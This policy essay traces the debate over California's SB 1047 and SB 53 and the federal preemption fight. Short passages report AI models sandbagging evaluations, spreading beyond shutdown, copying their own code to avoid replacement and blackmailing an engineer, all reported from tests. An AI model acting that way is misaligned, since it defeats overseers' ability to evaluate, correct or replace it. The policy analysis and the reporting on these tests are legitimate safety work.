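Ball attacked SB 1047 in February 2024, the week Wiener introduced it, when the text was stricter than the version Newsom later vetoed. His first complaint was that the bill applied the *precautionary principle*, the rule that nobody may do something new until they can show it is safe. Before training a model, developers would have had to decide whether they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that it would have a hazardous capability. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that developers can predict roughly how a model will score on standard tests, but not everything it will be able to do.

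To show how hard it is to exclude misuse, he had GPT-4 write a message, supposedly on behalf of a wastewater plant's IT director, asking all the plant's staff to reset their passwords. A hacker would only need to add a malicious link and fake the sender's address. The model had no way to detect that the request was dishonest, and whether the attack worked would depend on the plant's own defenses.

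His second complaint concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers can't stop users from removing the safeguards, so Ball thought the bill would effectively outlaw new open models. The bill also covered any model that performed as well as the largest models of 2024, however little it cost to build. Open developers were getting more performance out of smaller models almost every week, so Ball expected the rules to reach start-ups too.

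His third objection was that the bill held toolmakers responsible for the misuse of their tools. He argued that Apple can't guarantee that nobody will use a MacBook to commit a serious crime, and that every cybercrime requires a computer. He added that the harms listed in the bill were already illegal and that governments already put a lot of effort into policing them.

Zvi Mowshowitz went through the same draft section by section in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* and concluded that he or Ball must be extremely mistaken about what it said. He thought at most three existing models were good enough to fall under the bill, all of them closed, so it would not ban any open model then available. By his reading, models derived from someone else's were exempt, and a developer who couldn't vouch for a model's safety before training could still train it, test it and vouch for it afterward. He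 therefore saw the early safety decision as an optional way for companies to avoid the later steps.

He also rejected Ball's claim that a developer who was simply wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, he wrote that a company could face fines for failing in its duties, while perjury applied to people who lied.

Mowshowitz was right about how few models the draft covered at the time, but he missed a restriction on training. He wrote that nobody was saying a company could not train a model, unless he had overlooked it. Ball had quoted the clause, which required a developer that couldn't vouch for a model in advance to "refrain from initiating training" while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The final text dropped this ban and instead prohibited releasing or using a dangerous model, so Ball's first complaint, which was fair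 in February, was much weaker by August.

Mowshowitz and Ball were closer on open models than the tone of their exchange suggests. Mowshowitz did not explain how an open model with truly dangerous abilities could comply. He argued that if no safeguard can make such a model safe, the problem is the model, not a law that requires a safety assessment. Ball thought open models were good for innovation and safety, so he considered it a serious drawback if such models could not comply. They disagreed about whether California should accept that outcome.

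Mowshowitz himself worried mostly that the bill was too weak. A developer could make a model do badly on tests to avoid the rules, or a sufficiently aware model could do badly on purpose. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it would be useless against a model that had spread. He thought a company that wanted to ignore the law probably could. He also disliked California acting as if it were the federal government and called the public computing cluster a terrible idea.

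### Wiener's answers

Wiener had heard most of these objections many times by the time Piper spoke to him. He said he had rejected both a licensing requirement and *strict liability*, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. The bill required companies to do the safety testing they said they were already doing or intended to do. If the tests revealed a catastrophic risk, companies had to reduce it but not eliminate it.

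Piper said that some objections seemed to misunderstand negligence law, such as the complaint that the bill was like holding engine makers liable for car accidents. Wiener replied that engine makers are liable if a negligent design contributes to a crash. He argued that AI developers already faced much broader liability than his bill would create, because anyone they harm can sue them.

The engine comparison only partly answers Ball's MacBook example, because a badly designed engine fails while the driver is using it properly, whereas the hacker's computer works as designed. SB 1047 covered both situations: a developer could be responsible for harm its model caused or "materially enabled". Ball pointed out in Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a Lawfare podcast, that nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant.

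Wiener also left out a new state power when he compared the bill with existing law. An ordinary negligence suit begins after someone suffers harm, but SB 1047 would have let the state act against a company that broke the rules even if no one had been harmed yet. Anthropic objected to this pre-harm enforcement in its letter.

Wiener could cite two changes that addressed open models. A developer no longer had to be able to shut down copies outside its control, and anyone who changed a model enough became responsible for the new version. But the original developer still had to consider what others might do with the model. On the podcast, Ball corrected the host about the shutdown rule in fairness to the drafters, but said he still couldn't see how open versions of much more capable models would comply. He explained that Meta cannot watch what people do with a model they have downloaded, whereas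 OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT.

Critics had also warned that companies would leave California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to everyone who did business there, so companies could not avoid it by moving to Miami. His answer rebuts the warning, but it confirms one of Ball's fears, that a single state would set the rules for the whole country.

### Ball after the amendments

In August, Ball called Anthropic's letter sensible and said he had hoped for a workable compromise. But in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* he wrote that his main criticisms had hardly changed. He expected the new board to have too little expertise and to come under pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups threatened by AI. He also wrote that the bill still required developers to follow safety standards that did not exist, and that its liability rules would make open frontier models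 difficult or impossible.

Some of Ball's objections to details were strong. He argued that almost any model would give a determined user instructions for a cyberattack, and that the courts would have to decide when those instructions were too precise. Tests for nuclear or biological dangers can involve classified information, which developers might then have to show to a state official. The board needed members who understood such weapons, which Ball took as a sign that the job belonged to the federal government. Each developer would also have to write to the attorney general every year about how its safety plan might fail, and Ball thought officials would use those letters against open models.

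In the essay, Ball mainly argued that policy should respond to known facts. He asked readers to imagine that in 1984, the year Apple launched the Macintosh, a law had made computer makers responsible for any major harm done with their machines. He was sure the industry would have been worse for it. He wrote that AI might turn out to be different, and that if releasing models without testing became wildly irresponsible, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond. But he didn't believe the world was like that yet, and he promised to change his mind if new evidence appeared.

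In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz called the same amended text "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get." He and Ball nearly agreed on how burdensome the bill was relative to a serious danger, but they disagreed about whether to act before the danger was visible.

A report by an international group of experts, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls this the "evidence dilemma." Precautions based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but a government that waits for better evidence may be overtaken by a sudden advance in AI. Ball's rule works well for harms that start small but badly for an engineered epidemic, where the first clear evidence might be the epidemic itself. He would presumably reply that the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction. That is true, which is why it mattered so much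 how serious this one's drawbacks would be. He thought a high burden of proof was fair because permissionless innovation had served software so well.

### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Alexander, relaying the supporters' account, describes an unusual coalition that included Elon Musk and the Hollywood actors' union. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Representative Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic gave it measured support. In a poll whose wording both sides wrote together, Californians favored it by 62 percent to 25.

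In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he maintained that California had a role.

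Newsom's reasons for the veto only partly matched Ball's objections. Both men wanted more evidence, but Ball feared that the rules would reach small developers, while Newsom complained that they reached only big ones. Alexander doubted that anyone sincerely held Newsom's view. He also rejected a more generous reading of it, that the state should regulate whoever puts a model to use. He wrote that terrorists who adapt a model to make weapons can't be expected to comply with California's regulations. Klein made a related objection to the European Union's draft law in 2023, arguing that a general model has no single use to regulate.

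Alexander thought Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he owed favors to rich donors in the technology industry. Alexander's sources were anonymous supporters of the bill who had just lost, so this is a plausible suspicion at best.

Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, was conciliatory after it was vetoed. He urged people worried about AI safety not to join forces with unions and campaigners against misinformation on a much broader bill. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblower protection, and transparency, and predicted that something sensible would emerge if people made a real effort on any of these. On the Lawfare podcast a few days after the veto, he singled out publishing safety plans as "pretty smart."

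### Cowen, Klein and the others

Tyler Cowen linked to Ball's first post on his blog, as Mowshowitz notes with some exasperation, but a link is weak evidence of agreement. According to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Guide to SB 1047*, Cowen and Ball both warned that new regulators look for things to regulate and end up doing much more than their founders intended. This secondhand summary is slightly more informative than the link, and it fits Cowen's general distrust of giving the state more power over AI.

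The other authors' more general statements about AI should not be read as support for or opposition to either bill. In 2023 Klein wanted tests, better security at AI companies and some liability, all of which were in SB 1047, but he also doubted that auditors understood the models, and the bill relied on auditors. In an August 2024 essay, Yglesias compared people worried about AI to people who support regulating electric utilities. He described the bill's supporters sympathetically but did not assess its text. Pethokoukis later said he preferred grading models to requiring permission, a position that would suit a disclosure law better than SB 1047. Smith thought the danger was low in 2023, but that doesn't show what he thought of a bill on what companies might build next. Thompson's views on an AI bubble have no bearing on that bill.

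### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against SB 1047, co-led the group. It published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. According to the Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the report mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that it had no serious discussion of legal liability.

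SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the cost threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments and describe how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, intended uses and languages.

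All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks are protected if they report a serious danger. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

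SB 53 drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, its checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and its Board of Frontier Models. It keeps the public computing cluster as a plan that depends on future funding. In September 2025, legislators removed the outside audits that would have started in 2030. The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

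| | SB 1047, final text of 2024 | SB 53, law of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, and companies that spend over $10 million fine-tuning one | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with most duties reserved for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Duties before release | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, write and publish a safety plan, test for critical harm, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remains | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments; smaller ones publish basic facts |
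| Duties afterward | Yearly outside audit; report incidents within 72 hours | No audit; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, while the Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports |
| What happens on failure | Damages and court orders, plus fines of up to 10 and then 30 percent of computing costs after harm or an imminent threat | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

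Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) confirms that the attorney general enforces the penalties. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) puts the maximum at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

SB 53 does not specify what companies must promise in their frameworks, so a company could obey the law by adopting a weak one and following it. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise little, though a weak framework would at least be public. Transformer points out that courts might later use the published frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care, so some liability could return through ordinary lawsuits.

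In the signing announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Li and the group's two other leaders welcomed SB 53 as a move toward the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Transformer, writing after the audit requirement had been removed, argued that the bill relied more on trust than on verification, because catching a company that broke its own rules would depend almost entirely on someone inside speaking up.

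### Why Ball accepted it

Ball left the White House in the summer of 2025 and soon reviewed SB 53 alongside New York's similar RAISE Act. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, he applauded the drafters for respecting technical reality and showing some legislative restraint. He liked that the rules applied to large companies rather than particular models, which spared start-ups. He also liked that the companies would write their own safety plans without needing an official's approval.

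He still had many complaints. The bills focused on dangers such as bioweapons, which were not the main harms the public was experiencing. They were written as if frontier developers make only digital systems, though some might be building robots by 2030. He couldn't say whose problem the bills solved. Above all, he worried that later legislatures could easily turn published plans into detailed requirements.

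The September amendments addressed two of Ball's objections. He had warned that audits tend to become box-checking, and legislators removed them. He had also thought companies would have to report too many cases of models deceiving their developers, and suggested limiting the rule to deception that posed a material risk. The amended text covers deception only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The amendments also addressed industry objections, so Ball's criticism may not have prompted the changes. That month he told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would not make the average American trust AI companies, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." He put the chance that Newsom would sign by the end of September at about 75 percent, and Newsom signed on September 29.

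Ball had promised in 2024 to change his mind if the evidence changed, and there was new evidence by the time he reviewed SB 53. The Assembly committee's analysis describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor. In another, a model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Both findings came from artificial tests and were published after SB 1047 was vetoed. Ball did not base his review on this kind of evidence. He found the risks "believable enough" and thought governments should take unlikely disasters seriously, but nearly all the reasons he gave for preferring SB 53 were about how Wiener had written it.

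His remarks after the veto suggest the same thing. In the autumn of 2024, before those experiments appeared, he was already praising public safety plans and proposing a separate transparency bill. SB 53 also left out most of what he had disliked. It had no new board, let companies choose their own standards, and created no special liability for what other people did with open models. A similar bill would probably have satisfied him a year earlier.

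The later date mattered in one respect, because Ball could now compare SB 53 with worse laws. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, though he thought only several dozen would impose real regulation. Nevada and Illinois had restricted AI in mental health care, and he found those laws much more alarming than SB 53. The European Union had also published a more demanding code of practice, and Ball hoped that state laws like SB 53 would give America a lighter standard to offer other countries. An attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had failed that summer, so avoiding state legislation altogether was no longer realistic.

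Newsom's signing of SB 53 is harder to reconcile with the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. He had objected that SB 1047 relied on computing power and left out smaller models that might be equally dangerous. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, applies whether or not a model is in a high-risk setting, and places its main duties on even fewer companies. If that objection had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. He was probably also swayed by the bill's design, particularly the removal of liability and of the ban on dangerous releases, and by his own experts' recommendation of the approach.

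Much of the technology industry still objected to SB 53. Lobbyists who had warned that SB 1047 would crush small companies now complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The signed law includes a narrower provision that lets companies meet the incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal standard if the state has approved one.

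Mowshowitz's complaint that SB 1047 was easy to ignore and Ball's fear that the law will grow stricter both apply to SB 53. If a company's own tests show that a new model could help someone build a bioweapon, the company must disclose a summary of the assessment and follow its published plan. SB 53 bars the release only if that plan does. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027, to send the legislature its first recommendations on which models and companies the law should cover.

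## Should federal law override state AI laws?

A frontier AI company sells the same model in every state, so a California law can change what people use in Ohio. Dean Ball had worried since SB 1047 that California would end up setting the rules for the whole country. Because the Constitution puts federal law above state law, Congress can prevent that by passing a law that displaces state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call *preemption*.

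Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, looked at technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food and found that Congress rarely removed state rules without writing federal ones. A moratorium only suspends state laws for some years and puts nothing in their place. Legally it is still a kind of preemption, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. People in this debate often use the two words interchangeably, so a proposal's wording is less useful to know than what a company would still have to do once the state law no longer applied.

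Congress has occasionally barred states from regulating a subject while choosing to regulate it very little itself. In 1978 it barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut federal regulation of the same things. But Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that states kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licenses. Congress had decades of experience with airlines by then, and it left only one narrow subject to the market.

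### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. In the Senate, supporters of this moratorium renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted laws that don't single out AI, shortened it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise, then backed out and moved to strike the whole provision. According to *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, she argued that Congress had failed for decades to pass laws on online privacy, children's safety and deepfakes, while the states had acted. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

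That vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium. According to the same essay, the moratorium came close to passing, and the Center for American Progress (2025), which considered it dangerous, attributed its defeat to bad drafting and procedural problems. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators had little to gain from voting for the moratorium.

Republicans tried again in November, this time seeking to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Several House conservatives called it federal overreach, and Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the best place for it. The attempt failed in early December.

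President Trump instead signed an executive order on December 11. The Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws* describes how it directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also tells the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with the administration's goals, and it threatens the broadband funding of states that have such laws. But presidents cannot cancel state laws, and VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) note in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that the order does not itself preempt any.

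The threat to withhold broadband funding was also poorly targeted. *Friendly Fire*, an essay from the week of the order, compared how much each state stood to receive per resident. Alaska was due $1,387, while New York, one of the states with ambitious AI laws, was due less than $35.

Lawmakers finally proposed federal rules to go with preemption in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call (2026). The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, it would have given frontier developers federal duties on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, and it provided for independent organizations to verify their safety work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

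Industry, civil society groups and unions all had objections to the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

After seven weeks of revising the draft, the sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as setting uniform standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. It would override fewer state laws than the draft, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the override had no end date.

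In September three senators were negotiating a separate bill. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The same weekend, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that AI companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats take control of both houses in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members to want heavy regulation but notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes "a federal floor, not a ceiling", a national minimum that states could exceed. A floor would leave stricter state laws in force, so companies would not get the single set of rules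 they have asked for.

### Fifty tollbooths

The abundance agenda supplies an obvious argument for one national rule. If every state can regulate a product, somebody can block it in any of fifty places. Economist Patrick McLaughlin calls this "the 50-state tollbooth problem" in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, comparing AI companies to ships paying tolls along the Rhine in medieval Germany. The developers of the SunZia power line faced a similar problem.

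The number of states matters most if one bad law can affect everybody. Suppose each state had a 2 percent chance of passing a truly damaging law in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

The 2 percent figure is invented, and states copy one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Still, fifty fairly sensible legislatures could easily produce one law that causes trouble for the whole industry.

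Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* adds that a patchwork of state laws would burden start-ups more than large companies. Large companies have legal departments that can keep track of fifty sets of rules, while a start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers. On this view, the patchwork protects the companies that state legislators want to restrain.

But the number of AI laws is a poor measure of how burdensome they are. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 state AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen dealt with political advertising. Others set up study groups or funded research. Only Colorado had placed broad duties on developers of systems used in decisions such as hiring and housing.

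The comparison with a power line is also imperfect. The SunZia line couldn't reach Arizona without New Mexico's permission, but an AI company that dislikes one state's law can withhold a product there or follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. The tollbooth argument is strongest when state rules conflict, or when a state regulates how a company trains a model, because no company is going to train a separate model for each state.

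Car makers had a similar problem in the 1960s. California limited exhaust emissions first, and the industry treated it as a special case until New York and Pennsylvania considered rules of their own. Car makers then asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode the other states but let California continue to set its own limits, and car makers found two standards manageable.

Congress can also quickly override a single state's troublesome law. Less than a month after Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. This example weakens the case for blocking state AI laws before anyone knows what effects they will have, though Congress was less divided over food labels than it is over AI.

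Bullock thinks a better reason to act early is that rules written for a young technology can outlast the conditions that produced them and push an industry in the wrong direction. Ball made the same point to 80,000 Hours when he said that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices limit later ones.

### State rules or no rules

The other abundance argument starts from state capacity. A government needs to be able to act to prevent disasters, just as it does to build railways, and a moratorium would have stopped the states from acting without getting Congress to act. *Friendly Fire* describes the choice as "state standards versus federal nothing." It says supporters of preemption had made three attempts by December 2025 without proposing any federal standard.

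The history of online privacy gives little reason to expect a federal law to follow the moratorium, though its supporters could say one would. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill that would have overridden state privacy laws and limited the data companies could collect. Advertisers and technology companies had said they wanted a federal law, but they objected to important parts of this one. The bill never reached a vote in the full House, and four years later Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive privacy law. Companies would have had even less reason to compromise if a moratorium had been blocking state privacy laws.

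*The AI Industry's Revealed Preference* argues that AI companies mind the patchwork of state laws much less than they claim. If those laws really threatened their existence, the companies would accept serious federal rules to get rid of them. Venture investment in American AI start-ups rose 85 percent in 2025, to $211 billion, while states were passing AI laws. This is good evidence that state laws weren't crippling the industry, though investment might have been higher without them, and stricter laws may be coming.

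Leaving states free to regulate AI doesn't guarantee a capable regulator either. Ball had already argued in the debate over SB 1047 that judging weapons risks was a federal job. Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that the case for federal law is strongest for the development of large models, which is a national business and raises national security questions. Unlike the moratorium, the 2026 bills would have imposed federal duties on companies, so the dispute over them is mainly about how much state law to give up in return, and for how long.

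Congress also has a new reason to want its own law. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter post that favors a national framework, says that members of both parties had become more interested in a deal because the White House had been blocking frontier models in an opaque and unpredictable way. Companies that wanted the federal government to protect them from state laws now had to worry about federal restrictions as well.

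### Ball's offer to the states

After the moratorium failed, Ball drafted a bill in the autumn of 2025 that set out a trade of this kind. He called it the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) and explained it in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*.

Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks, much as SB 53 requires. Companies whose language models have many monthly users would have to publish a *model specification*, which describes how the developer wants its model to behave. They would also have to say how they identify children and what they change for them.

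Ball set separate thresholds because the two groups overlap only partly. Character.AI makes popular companion chatbots but probably doesn't spend enough on research to fall under the first duty. Safe Superintelligence spends a great deal and plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence. Ball thinks the public should know how such a company handles danger, but sees no point in a specification for a product nobody can use.

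In return, states would be unable for three years to pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI, and they could apply their ordinary consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws. After three years the limits on states would expire, but the federal disclosure duties would remain. Unlike the moratorium, the proposal would therefore leave the public better informed than before, even if Congress did nothing more in that time.

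For most other harms, Ball relies on the *common law*, the judge-made rules that let injured people sue. He had recently changed his mind about it and thought it would work well for at least a few years. He knows that lawsuits are of little use after a catastrophe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he mocked the answer that "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic" and said sarcastically that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. Under his bill, protection against that kind of disaster would depend mostly on disclosure, which helps only if somebody acts on what a company reveals.

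Bullock thinks Congress should override state law only on subjects where it adopts a policy of its own. He calls Ball's bill a good starting point for discussion, but it doesn't entirely meet that test. The bill sets a federal policy on disclosure, but it would override state laws on pricing and discrimination without setting a federal rule on either. On mental health, a developer would have to disclose what its chatbot does when a child talks about suicide, but a state could not pass a law requiring the developer to improve that response.

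Ball chose these subjects because he thought states were likely to regulate them badly or too soon, as he believed Nevada and Illinois had done with mental health. He also suspects that legislators are regulating AI partly out of frustration, because courts and the Constitution kept them from regulating social media. Blackburn, by contrast, blamed Congress for the failure to control technology companies in those years, and thought this failure was a reason to let the states continue regulating.

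Three years is also a long time in AI. Ball told 80,000 Hours that some people in San Francisco call anything more than about two years away "long term", and that he expected general superintelligence in perhaps five to ten years. He admits that the country has not yet decided what it wants from AI policy, which makes it hard to choose which state laws to override. He therefore proposes that federal law override state laws on only a few subjects, and that the override expire on a fixed date.

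### Where the other authors might stand

There are three main positions on preemption. Ball would override state laws only in exchange for a federal standard, though the one he proposes is light. Supporters of the moratorium would have overridden state laws even without a federal standard. A third group would leave the states free to regulate. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, comes close to this position by proposing a federal floor for dangers such as extinction and letting states go further. He thinks fifty legislatures working simultaneously will come up with more good ideas than a single regulator.

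Ball's position is clear because he wrote a bill. The other authors' general opinions about AI aren't enough to assign them to a group, although some of those opinions are relevant.

Klein wants governments to practice by regulating children's AI companions first. A moratorium would have denied states that practice. Ball's bill would also have limited it by restricting state laws on mental health, which many companion chatbot laws concern. But Klein's argument equally supports a strict federal law on children's chatbots, so it counts against a moratorium that sets no federal rules, not against preemption in general.

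Smith's main fear is an engineered virus, which would spread across state borders. That is a reason to want a national rule, but also for a state that is ready to act not to wait for one. Pethokoukis objects to making AI companies get permission from the federal government, but that objection is consistent with wanting Congress to restrain the states or with simply wanting fewer rules everywhere.

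Yglesias was taking the danger of AI seriously by September 2026. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (Yglesias, 2026), he recalled hosting Kelsey Piper on his podcast in 2021 to explain why people should care about AI safety. He said he had become so used to the subject that he misjudged how big a story an Anthropic researcher's resignation would be. His concern, Piper's long interest in AI safety, Thompson's argument about an AI bubble, and Demsas's reporting on housing don't settle whether states should be free to regulate AI.

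Mowshowitz better shows how someone can want a national rule without wanting to block state laws. He defended SB 1047 even though he disliked California doing the federal government's job.

The Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation policy group, shares a word with the title of Klein and Thompson's book but is separate from the liberal abundance writers. News that "abundance" advocates support preemption may refer to the institute, and its positions should not be attributed to those writers.

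### The comparison with zoning

On housing, abundance authors support letting a higher level of government overrule a lower one. When a suburb bans apartments, its residents keep their quiet streets, while people who would have lived there pay higher rents elsewhere. Those people can't vote in the suburb, but many can vote in the state. Scott Wiener used state law to make cities accept more homes, and federal preemption could now override his AI laws in the same way.

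Fu and Phillips-Robins describe an economic principle that the most local government able to manage a problem should handle it, if that government also bears the effects of its decisions. Housing shortages spread across whole regions, so states are better placed than suburbs to decide on zoning. A dangerous AI model could hurt people in every state, which is a reason for Congress to regulate it. A school's use of chatbots mostly affects families nearby, so the state can decide. Someone who follows this principle could support both zoning reform and a federal law on frontier safety but still oppose a moratorium on nearly all state AI laws.

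Which rules would remain also matters. Thompson's proposal for housing "by right" would end the neighbors' veto but keep the building code, which requires fire exits. The 2025 moratorium would have removed safety rules for AI, the equivalent of the building code, as well. Ball's bill falls between the two, because developers would have to publish their safety plans but could largely decide what to put in them.

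The evidence that state rules do harm is also weaker for AI. Economists have decades of data on rents and house prices that show what restrictive zoning does, while Bullock wrote in late 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. An abundance author could reply that reformers waited far too long on zoning, and that rules are much easier to change before people have organized their lives around them. Fu and Phillips-Robins partly agree. They think the best time for Congress to step in is after state laws have begun to conflict but before those laws are entrenched.

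States have more power over their cities than Congress has over the states. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't simply forbid states to legislate on a subject, but has to create a federal scheme that regulates private companies or people.

Food labeling offers a way to do that while keeping the states as regulators. In the late 1980s, manufacturers feared a tangle of state labeling rules, while state officials feared that a federal law would be weak and unenforced. Congress wrote strict national rules and let the states enforce them but not change them. A similar law for frontier AI would give companies one rulebook, and a state attorney general could still sue them if the federal government did nothing.

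## Should government be able to block or license a model?

A national law on frontier AI would still have to settle how much power officials get. SB 53 lets officials read a company's safety plan. By the spring of 2026, people in Washington were discussing whether officials should also be able to keep a model off the market. They could do this either by requiring a license or by letting companies release models unless officials block them.

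The difference between licensing and a power to block matters most when officials are slow. Suppose an agency can test ten models a year and companies finish fifteen. The five untested models would have to wait under licensing, but would reach the public if the agency only had a power to block. People will prefer licensing if they mainly fear a disaster and a power to block if they mainly fear delay.

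### Normal in the jobs data, abnormal in its dangers

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he had seen on the subject.

Thompson listed the troubles that normal technologies bring. Railroads produced bubbles, oil produced a monopoly, and the combustion engine put farmhands out of work. Meatpacking plants and coal mines were dangerous until regulators caught up, and lock pickers have always competed with lock makers. Someone can therefore expect AI to bring a crash, layoffs, accidents and a wave of hacking and still call it a normal technology, which makes the thesis hard to disprove.

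He thought the economic evidence fitted it well. Three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still couldn't do any 2022 job, even a translator's, from start to finish without supervision.

Thompson then asked what would follow if the thesis were wrong. He described *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model builds a better model, which then builds a better one. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance of reaching recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent. The first country to reach it might gain a lasting advantage.

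Employment figures can't be used to decide this question, because a model that could help someone make a virus wouldn't affect them until somebody used it to do so. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point in their reply to Thompson, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument about jobs depends on how slowly organizations adopt new tools, and they note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt one.

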